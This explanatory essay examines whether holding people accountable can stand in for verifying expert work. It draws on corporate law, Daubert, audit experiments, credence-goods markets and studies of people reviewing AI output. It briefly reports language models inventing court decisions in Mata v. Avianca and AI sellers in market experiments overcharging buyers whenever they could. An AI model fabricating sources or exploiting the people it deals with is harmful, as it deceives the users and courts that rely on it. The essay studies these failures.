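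According to Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a set of teaching materials, this is the only case in which Delaware courts have made directors with no personal stake in a deal pay for carelessness. The cost of directors' insurance rose sharply. Delaware then let companies use their charters to waive damages for careless decisions, and such waivers are now standard.

Companies also began to buy fairness opinions, letters in which an investment bank calls the price fair. The court had said that the law doesn't require them, but The Middle Market's *Regarding Fairness Opinions, Pros Ask What's Fair* explains that most public companies have sought them since the ruling to protect themselves against lawsuits. This is the weakness of a negligence rule described earlier, where people aim for whatever a court will accept as proper care.

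A board may learn little from such a letter. In March 2008 the investment bank Lazard told the board of Bear Stearns, which was close to bankruptcy, that $2 a share was a fair price. Eight days later, after shareholders protested and the buyer raised its offer, Lazard said that $10 was fair. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2008) asked how both opinions could be true. They could because the board was selling, so if $2 was enough, $10 was too. But a board that relied on the first opinion would not have learned that it could get five times as much.

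Research on fairness opinions is mixed. In *Are fairness opinions fair?*, Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009) studied mergers between 1994 and 2003, in which 80% of target companies and 37% of buyers obtained an opinion. The targets' opinions did not affect the deal's outcome. Buyers with an opinion paid a smaller premium, but their shares returned 2.3% less on announcement than those of buyers without one. Investors may have suspected that the directors wanted cover for a bad deal. Companies may also buy opinions mainly for deals that worry them, and in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, Liu (2015) found no harm to shareholders after adjusting for this kind of selection.

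Cain, in *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, found that banks working for the buyer tended to value the other company well above the offer price, which made the purchase look like a bargain. Banks working for the company being bought valued it accurately on average, and their opinions contained useful information that hadn't been public. A fairness opinion can therefore include a real check, but directors get the same legal protection from a biased valuation unless somebody notices the bias.

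### Judges as gatekeepers for expert witnesses

American judges also decide which expert witnesses a jury may hear. Many courts used to admit a scientific method if specialists in the field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court's ruling gave federal judges the harder job of assessing for themselves whether an expert's method was reliable. The Court told them to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate," as quoted by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank.

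Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, disagreed with this part of the ruling. He wrote that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and he suspected some other judges wouldn't either.

Eight years later, there was good evidence that he was right. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) asked a representative sample of 400 state judges to explain how they would apply the main *Daubert* criteria.

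| Criterion | What it would mean for a method of predicting when shafts break | Judges who clearly understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | Could a test show that the method is wrong? | About 5% |
| Error rate | How often does the method give a wrong answer? | 4% |
| Peer review | Have other specialists examined the method before publication? | 71% |
| General acceptance | Do most specialists rely on the method? | 82% |

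Most judges understood peer review and general acceptance, the two criteria that let them rely on other experts' opinions. Very few could explain the two criteria for how the method performs against the facts. If a whole profession shares a mistake, peer review and general acceptance won't reveal it, because the experts' agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The survey may understate how well judges understand scientific evidence in court. They had to explain the terms in a telephone interview, and some worked in states that hadn't adopted *Daubert*. In a real case, lawyers on both sides would explain the terms and point out weaknesses in the evidence, which is how Leventhal expected judges to learn.

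An experiment by Kovera and McAuliff (2000) came closer to a real decision. Florida judges read about a lawsuit in which an expert wanted to present a psychological study. Some read about a sound version of the study, and others about a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no clear difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence, so the fraction for their approval in the odds formula was close to one.

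*Daubert* changed what happened in court, at least for a time. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* reports that Dixon and Gill (2001) examined published opinions in federal civil cases and found that the reliability of expert evidence came up in 68% to 71% of the cases from the four years before the ruling and 76% to 89% of those from the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find an expert unreliable. The rate of such findings later fell, perhaps because lawyers learned to choose better experts or prepare them better.

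These figures don't show whether judges excluded the right experts. It is also unclear how much the wording of the test matters. Cheng and Yoon (2005) reasoned that if *Daubert* were stricter, defendants in states with the older test would try harder to move their cases to federal court. They compared New York, which kept the older test, with Connecticut, which switched to *Daubert*, and found no sign that the switch made a difference.

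In criminal cases, judges kept admitting forensic methods that nobody had properly tested. In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council reported that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. It called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with this. A *Daubert* hearing depends on someone challenging the expert, and many defendants can't afford an expert of their own.

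### What procedure secured

Procedure improved the science in *Ethyl*, but mostly before the case reached a judge. In its first report on lead, the EPA used an equation to predict the lead in a person's blood from the lead in the air, but the equation did not properly account for diet. The EPA dropped it after manufacturers pointed out its faults. For the final rule, the agency made a more modest calculation that it could compare with laboratory results. At one level of lead in the air, the agency predicted that 29% of a person's lead would come from breathing. Researchers who observed a volunteer for 160 days measured 28%.

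The manufacturers looked for faults because the rule would cost them money, and they employed scientists who could find them. The procedure required the EPA to publish its reasoning and consider the replies, which gave people who could check the work a chance to do so. The secret surveillance court has no such opponent, and the subpostmasters could not see Fujitsu's records.

The opportunity to comment has to come before the agency issues its rule. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit itself had given the EPA 30 days to reach a decision, and the agency published its final report on the same day as the rule, so nobody could comment on that version of the report beforehand. Judge George MacKinnon dissented and would have sent the rule back to the EPA for a proper round of comments.

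Stated reasons and an organized record also help later reviewers. The justices in *State Farm* could see from the regulators' explanation that the regulators hadn't considered requiring only airbags. In *Ethyl*, by contrast, Bazelon complained that the judges had wasted a lot of time reconstructing what the EPA had done and when. He thought an agency should have to digest its evidence as well as compile it.

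Procedure can also make a decision legitimate, even when nobody knows whether it is correct. O'Connor wrote that Congress, the agencies, state legislatures and ultimately the public should decide how far to rely on nuclear power. By deferring, judges leave that choice to people who answer to voters, directly or indirectly. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they think the authorities treated them fairly.

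People can feel fairly treated even when they had no influence on the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a work target and let some of them comment on it only after the experimenter had said it was final. These students still considered the procedure fairer than did students who had no chance to comment.

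## Experiments on answerability with and without checking

Experiments can show how accountability changes people's work, because researchers can make some people answer for their work and leave others alone. Court cases and disasters don't offer that comparison. An ideal experiment for the pump manager's problem would separately vary whether she has to answer for her approval and whether anybody can check the analysis. None of the studies below does exactly this with expert work, so the evidence has to come from comparing them.

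The comparison gives much more support to the claim that accountability can partly compensate for missing verification than to the claim that it can replace verification. People who had to answer for their work tended to do better when they could check it themselves or when someone else could find out whether it was good. When neither was possible, or when few errors had consequences, researchers mostly found that accountability had little or no effect, or did harm.

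### Explaining a judgment to someone else

In a typical psychology experiment on accountability, a researcher gives students a problem and tells some of them they will have to explain their answer afterwards. In a 1983 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence from a murder trial. Those who didn't expect to be questioned gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict did not. People told only after reading the evidence were also biased, so the warning had to come before they made up their minds.

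Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the large literature that followed and concluded that only quite specific kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People need to know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and how people reasoned rather than a particular result.

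If people know what their audience thinks, they may simply agree with it. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always influences decisions, but sometimes by making people conform. *Do the Right Thing* reports a similar effect among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate.

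Thinking harder can also make a judgment worse. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted a student's grades from a useful fact, such as how many hours he studied, mixed with irrelevant details about him. People who had to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant details more weight, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. Hall (2015) lists other harms linked to accountability, including wasted resources and more stereotyping of older people.

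The review's most important finding for the pump manager is that accountability does little about errors that people could avoid only with special training, for example in statistics. Lerner and Tetlock found that it does reduce errors people make through inattention, provided they already have what they need to do better. Expecting questions from her directors might lead the manager to notice that two pages of the analysis give different loads, but it won't teach her the mathematics of metal fatigue. Her directors can't follow the mathematics either, so they are not the well-informed audience for which accountability seems to work best.

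Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used problems whose answers the researchers knew. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, looked at harder tasks, which were politically charged or depended heavily on chance. Accountability generally didn't improve performance on these tasks and sometimes made it worse, although certain kinds of accountability helped in some settings.

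### Scoring people on their reasoning or on their results

An overseer who can't judge results may prefer to hold experts responsible for how they reason. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes how laboratory research long favoured this approach. People who had to explain their reasoning tended to think more carefully, while people who had to answer for results sometimes became anxious or put more money into a failing project to avoid admitting a mistake. The chapter also points out blind spots in this research.

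Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argued that blaming analysts after each failed prediction encourages "bureaucratic symbolism", and that US intelligence agencies should measure the accuracy of forecasts instead. A forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community later offered a chance to compare the two approaches.

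During the 2014–15 forecasting season, researchers studied 1,850 forecasters, who could answer up to 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. All the forecasters in the main experiment first took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or an equal mixture of both.

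The measure of accuracy was the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, if a forecaster gave probability $p$ to the answer that turned out to be right, her score was

$$(1-p)^2 + \big(0-(1-p)\big)^2 = 2(1-p)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the right answer a 75% probability scored 0.125, and one who gave it 50% scored 0.5. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average.

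| What the forecasters answered for | Score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.41 |

The last row is the least reliable. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to the groups in the first three rows, but they recruited those in the last row separately and gave them no training, so these forecasters may have differed from the others in several ways. The gap between the accuracy and reasoning groups grew during the season, though it was much smaller for individual forecasters, at about 0.02 points.

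The reasoning group did worst of the three, which is surprising because the researchers had good evidence for their measure of reasoning. Half of the measure was based on habits, such as updating forecasts often, that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons. The other half was based on other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations. A different measure might have worked better, but few companies could test theirs on three years of data first.

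The reasoning group's explanations were more persuasive. Other forecasters changed their own forecast after reading one 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. Most changes were improvements, so sharing explanations was useful. But a change prompted by the reasoning group improved a reader's forecast no more than one prompted by the accuracy group. An overseer who can judge only the explanation therefore can't assume that a more convincing one is more accurate.

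The researchers could hold people responsible for accuracy because every question had a definite answer within months. Scoring a fatigue analysis this way could take years.

### When the operator has other instruments

Even people who can check a machine's advice often don't. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that indicated when to act and what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

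The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who relied on it missed an average of 2.4 of these six, while students without an aid missed 0.2. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.9 times out of six, and only one never did. They still handled more of the 100 events correctly than the students without an aid (89 against 84), so using the aid was reasonable, but they should have glanced at the instruments before following its instructions.

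*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) then tested whether accountability would help. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who had to answer for another part of the job, such as tracking the target, didn't benefit in the same way. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had earlier reported less of this bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

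Checking in these experiments took a second or two, and the checking model's $d$, the chance that someone who looked would catch an error, was close to one. Accountability only had to overcome inattention, which Lerner and Tetlock would expect it to do well. If the researchers had covered the gauges, the students could have worried about the aid's advice but would have had nothing to compare it with, like the pump manager, who has no gauge for fatigue life.

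Accountability didn't always help, even with reliable instruments. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the idea again with professional pilots in a simulated modern cockpit. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because it is hard for an experimenter to add much to the responsibility an airline pilot already feels. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking.

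In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched images for targets in a simulated combat task. Some had an aid that was right 80% of the time, and others had one that was right 60% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who had to answer for their performance. These students, like the others, could check the images themselves. Recent trials with AI advice are a harder test of accountability, because people often can't find the answer by looking more closely.

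### A market where sellers had to solve the problem

A driver whose car breaks down can usually tell afterwards whether the garage fixed it, but not whether the car needed all the work on the bill. Economists call such services *credence goods*. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran a small experimental market for them with 936 students. Their experiment provides the strongest evidence that accountability can substitute for a buyer's ability to judge expert work.

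Each buyer was equally likely to have a major or a minor problem and didn't know which. A seller posted a price for each of two treatments, and the buyer decided whether to trade. If the buyer agreed, the seller learned which problem the buyer had, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. The major treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem. The minor one cost 2 points and solved only a minor problem. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and buyers and sellers who didn't trade received 1.6 points each. Participants played 16 rounds.

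Dulleck and colleagues varied two safeguards. *Liability* meant that the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. *Verifiability* meant that the buyer could see which treatment she received, so the seller couldn't charge for a major treatment after providing a minor one. This is much weaker than verification in the sense used so far, because a buyer can see that the garage replaced her gearbox without knowing whether the old one was faulty.

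The results below come from the simplest version of the market, in which the experimenters matched each buyer with one seller at random and buyers couldn't recognize sellers they had met before.

| | Neither safeguard | Treatment visible | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Major problems that got only a minor treatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
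| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Standard theory predicted that either safeguard would be enough. If buyers can see the treatment, a seller can prove his honesty by choosing prices that give him the same profit on minor and major treatments. For example, he could charge 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, earning 4 either way. Sellers in the experiment rarely did this. They most often charged 6 and 8, which earned them 4 points on a minor treatment and 2 on a major one, so they made more by leaving major problems unsolved. Liability removed the option of leaving problems unsolved. It also left buyers better off, although they paid higher prices and sellers still charged the major price for 75% of minor treatments given to buyers with minor problems.

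Other common remedies did less. Letting buyers recognize sellers raised trade from 45% to 63% when there were no safeguards, but sellers didn't treat buyers any better. Competition lowered prices, but without safeguards buyers and sellers achieved only 13% of the possible gains, compared with 92% when competition came with liability.

Once sellers were liable, the market worked well even though buyers never learned to diagnose anything. But liability didn't replace verification in this experiment, because the computer in effect ran a perfect test on every job before the buyer received it. No seller faced a complaint, a judge or a fine. Instead, the computer, which had assigned each buyer's problem, offered sellers only treatments that would solve it.

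A real court would have to find out whether the seller had solved the problem. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that strict liability requires some way to verify the outcome. They give the example of pain, which a patient can feel but can't easily prove to a court. The experiment therefore shows that buyers can do without expertise when somebody else can establish whether the work succeeded, but not that liability works when nobody can.

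The sellers also received a perfect diagnosis for free. They could cheat but couldn't make an honest mistake, so we can learn little from the experiment about a fatigue analysis that is wrong because its author misunderstood the problem. Experts who are uncertain and can be sued for doing too little have a reason to do too much. Dulleck and colleagues suggest this is one reason why unnecessary treatment is a bigger problem in medicine than in their market.

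Researchers have since rerun the design with AI systems as buyers and sellers. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), every AI buyer chose to trade once sellers were liable. The AI sellers overcharged whenever they could, unless researchers had told them to care about fairness. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) also assumes that the diagnosis is perfect and that sellers must solve the problem. These markets can show how AI sellers behave under the rule, but they too leave out the difficulty of enforcing it.

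### Named auditors and doctors who can be sued

Outside the laboratory, somebody has to discover a failure before liability can have any effect. The people who answer for audits and medical care usually have the expertise to check their own work, so they are easier cases than the pump manager.

From 2009, the partner in charge of a British company's audit had to sign the report in their own name, instead of only the firm's. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) found signs that audits improved. Companies' profits included fewer unexplained adjustments, which can indicate manipulation, and fewer companies narrowly met a profit target. Auditors also expressed reservations about accounts more often. Audit fees rose, possibly because partners did more work or wanted to be paid for the added risk.

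The United States tried a weaker version in 2017. Audit firms had to name the partner in a separate filing, but the partner didn't have to sign the report. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham et al., 2019) compared companies affected by the new rule with several control groups and found little evidence that audit quality or fees changed.

Signing personally may make auditors more careful than having their names listed in a database. American partners may also have already expected lawsuits and inspections, so that publishing their names added little. The British result is less certain than it looks because the rule arrived during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Both studies also relied on indirect signs of quality, since outsiders can't observe whether an audit missed something.

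If the British improvement is real, it probably came from partners who used expertise they already had. A partner who is about to sign can reopen the files, question the team or order another test.

Doctors can face much larger penalties than a name on a report. Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, most of which compared places or periods in which doctors faced different risks of being sued. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. The reviewers concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not linked to better care.

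This result can be reconciled with the credence goods experiment, where liability prevented every bad treatment, because liability reaches very few bad treatments in American hospitals. A large study of patients in New York in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. In the checking model, the specialist's $5,000 check was worth $20,000 to her when half of the missed errors were traced to her. If only 2% are traced, the check is worth $800 and she won't pay for it. Insurance weakens her incentive further by paying most of the damages.

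Most of the studies in the review measured the effects of somewhat stricter or looser liability, for example after a state limits damages. They can't show what would happen if nobody could sue a doctor. Doctors also have patients in front of them and colleagues who notice poor work, so a legal penalty may add little to their existing reasons to be careful.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Audits can increase the chance that somebody discovers a problem. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Each village elected a team to buy the materials and hire workers. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some of the villages and told them before construction began that they would certainly be audited. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the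 road and read out their findings at a village meeting.

To measure theft, Olken sent his own engineers to every village after construction. They dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, asked suppliers about prices and asked workers about wages. He compared the estimated cost with what the village reported spending. Some sand and gravel disappears during any construction, so his team also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss. The engineers' survey was separate from the government audit, and Olken used it to measure whether the audit had worked.

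In villages that didn't expect an audit, about 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing. The threat of a guaranteed audit reduced this share by about eight percentage points. Villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit, which suggests the threat mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

The government auditors mostly found faults in paperwork, such as missing receipts or a badly run tender. Villages with better scores for administration had less money missing, so the paperwork was informative, and the auditors' focus on it isn't good evidence for Michael Power's view of audits as a ritual. The auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road showed no clear relation to missing money. A village official who invents 300 sacks of cement may find it hard to invent convincing receipts, just as the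 makers of the fake medical implant couldn't supply an incision diagram.

Still, about a fifth of the spending was missing even where an audit was certain. Procedural faults seldom prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. As in the earlier audit calculation, auditing everything may not deter cheating that auditors can't prove. The audits' effect seemed largest where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

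In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors didn't look at who was hired, so some officials may have given jobs to relatives in place of some of the money they would have stolen. They may also have hired relatives to find reliable workers.

In a second experiment in the same villages, Olken tried to make the project teams more accountable to local people. The teams already had to explain their spending at public meetings, but few villagers would attend without an invitation. He distributed 300 or 500 invitations in some villages, and attendance rose by about 40%. In others he handed out anonymous comment forms with the invitations and had the results read aloud. Neither measure clearly reduced the total amount missing.

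The invitations' one substantial effect was to reduce missing wages from 37% of reported labour costs to 18%. Missing spending on materials, which cost much more, did not change. A worker knows whether he was paid and gains personally by complaining if he wasn't, but he gains very little by investigating the thickness of the gravel. Olken thinks this difference in incentives explains the result better than a difference in knowledge, partly because villagers tended to be more suspicious where prices for materials were inflated.

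However, officials hardly ever inflated prices. Nearly all the missing money came from inflated quantities, and the villagers' suspicions weren't related to those. The villagers may therefore have lacked a way to check as well as a reason to. The engineers had to dig to measure the rock under a finished road because it can't be seen from the surface.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor who can check the facts may still choose not to report them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client.

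Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories. About half continued under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of sites and repeated some of the measurements.
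- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports agreed with the repeated measurements.

The old system had the usual features of accountability. A named, qualified auditor signed each report, and the regulator could bar dishonest auditors. Yet a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did.

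The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution, especially those that had polluted most. The auditors had the same kind of training and equipment as before, so most of the improvement came from better reasons to tell the truth. This is good evidence for compensation. Technicians rechecked only a fraction of the measurements, but this helped make the rest more reliable.

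The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the four changes. Random assignment and central payment might have helped on their own, because an auditor who can't lose a client has less reason to lie. But he would also have less reason to climb the chimney to take a measurement if nobody might repeat it. The extra pay in the second year depended directly on the repeated measurements, and the researchers needed them to know that the reports had become more accurate.

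A company could copy most of this arrangement for fatigue analyses. It could choose the reviewer at random, pay her from a budget the design team doesn't control, and test a sample of the shafts she approved on a rig. Without the rig, it could still stop the design team from picking a friendly reviewer, but it would have no measurements to compare with her verdicts.

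## People held responsible for approving AI output

Regulators, professional bodies and courts hold people responsible for the AI output they approve. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, these people often have no instruments for checking it and no one who might repeat their checks.

### What the rules require of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training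 and authority.

Article 14 requires actual verification for one kind of system, software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Reviewers can confirm a match by comparing two photographs, but a recruiter has no similar way to confirm a prediction about how well an applicant will do a job.

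These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and benefits, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, stated that the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI. Under its guidance, a doctor who follows an AI system's advice should be able to explain why, and one who departs from it should record the reason. The guidance doesn't bind the state boards. Doctors who follow it may still find it easier, after a bad outcome, to defend having agreed with the system than having overruled it.

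Lawyers face a stricter rule than executives, who can plead ignorance if they sign false accounts. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as he knows "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who made no inquiry therefore can't plead ignorance. In guidance quoted by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), the American Bar Association says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the AI tool and the task. Some courts also want an explicit promise. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one state now requires filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, considered requiring a special certificate for AI use but decided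 against it.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have a similar rule. Each change carries a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the legal right to submit the code but doesn't vouch for its quality. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the line, and that person must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for a written policy, didn't commit to enforcing it.

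For any nontrivial bug report, the current policy also requires AI assistants to try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. They must then test their fix and state plainly anything they couldn't test. The policy explains that maintainers, who decide what goes into the kernel, waste too much time on unverified reports. A reproducer saves them time in a way that a contributor's promise to take responsibility doesn't, because they can run it without trusting the person who sent it.

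### Doctors and a failing AI system

A randomized trial published in November 2026 tested whether doctors can perform the oversight described in Article 14. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. For each recording, participants received a recommendation from an AI system they believed to be 96% accurate.

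The researchers had in fact scripted the recommendations. The system was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the screen also showed the sound wave of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked about changes.

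These results look less bleak when the reviewers are compared with the system alone. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so participants could answer correctly only by rejecting it. They rejected 58% of the recommendations, a substantial share. In the first block, however, they would have scored 90% by accepting everything, and using their own judgment lowered their score by nine percentage points.

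Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation. This didn't help, although researchers often suggest it because people who have committed to an answer should find it easier to disagree with advice. In the last block, this group scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first, but with 24 people in each group, that difference is uncertain. The initial answers of those who classified first stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, so they must have changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their own judgment also dropped before their trust in the system did.

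The trial didn't vary accountability. Nobody's licence or patient was at risk, so a doctor on a ward might try harder. She would also know more about the patient, but she would have other work to do and less time.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once. This makes a drop in the AI system's accuracy much easier to detect. Suppose a hospital obtains a definite diagnosis for 30 of the patients whose heart sounds the system classified, and raises an alarm if the system got eight or more wrong. If the system is still 90% accurate, the chance of a false alarm is under 1%. If its accuracy has fallen to 60%, the chance of an alarm is about 96%. The hospital can do this without relying on doctors to stay vigilant, as long as it has the 30 diagnoses.

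### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

Training didn't prevent doctors from relying on bad AI advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a course on using AI. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to spot a language model's errors. The doctors then diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced their reliance on bad advice.

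A 2026 study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found that clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI system was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. Their confidence was not related to whether the system was correct.

Experts can also be too reluctant to accept AI output. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists examined 200 heart ultrasounds for a dangerous narrowing of a valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. An AI system had correctly flagged all of these cases, but when the cardiologists could see its results, their error rate fell only slightly.

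A reviewer's approval is weak evidence if she defers to the AI or stubbornly sticks to her own view, because in both cases her verdict hardly depends on whether the advice is good. The cardiologists might have resisted a faulty system very well, but they benefited little from a good one.

Reviewers do better when they have something to compare the advice with. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, which is probably why they rejected over half of the wrong recommendations even though few realized the system was failing. Expertise also helps. In an earlier mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners.

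A 2025 trial with law students suggests the tool's design also matters. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had the students complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Work done with o1-preview contained some invented material, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as little as work done without AI. Vincent AI bases its answers on legal documents it retrieves, which students can open and read. The tool may have made fewer mistakes, or the students may have caught more of them. The trial can't show which, but either would help a busy reviewer.

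### Lawyers and invented cases

Fabricated legal citations test how well accountability works when checking is easy. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and quotations. A lawyer has several advantages that the pump manager lacks. He can look up a case in minutes and was trained to do so, his signature is on the filing, his opponent has every reason to look for mistakes, and the judge can punish him.

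The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. In 2023 two lawyers submitted a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, the two submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of court decisions about AI fabrications. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Many involve people without a lawyer. Using the database file from 12 October, Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving such people and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

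The number of cases Charlotin logs worldwide per quarter has recently begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools. If he is right, we can infer little from it about whether sanctions work. The latest figure may still rise, since new decisions can take time to reach the database.

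These counts include only what somebody noticed and reported. The database leaves out fake citations that no judge mentioned, and it covers the United States best because American court records are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the British barrister Lee (2026), lists 100 British entries, some of them only suspected, and attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. A few hundred American lawyers a year is a tiny share of the profession, but the counts can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked every citation.

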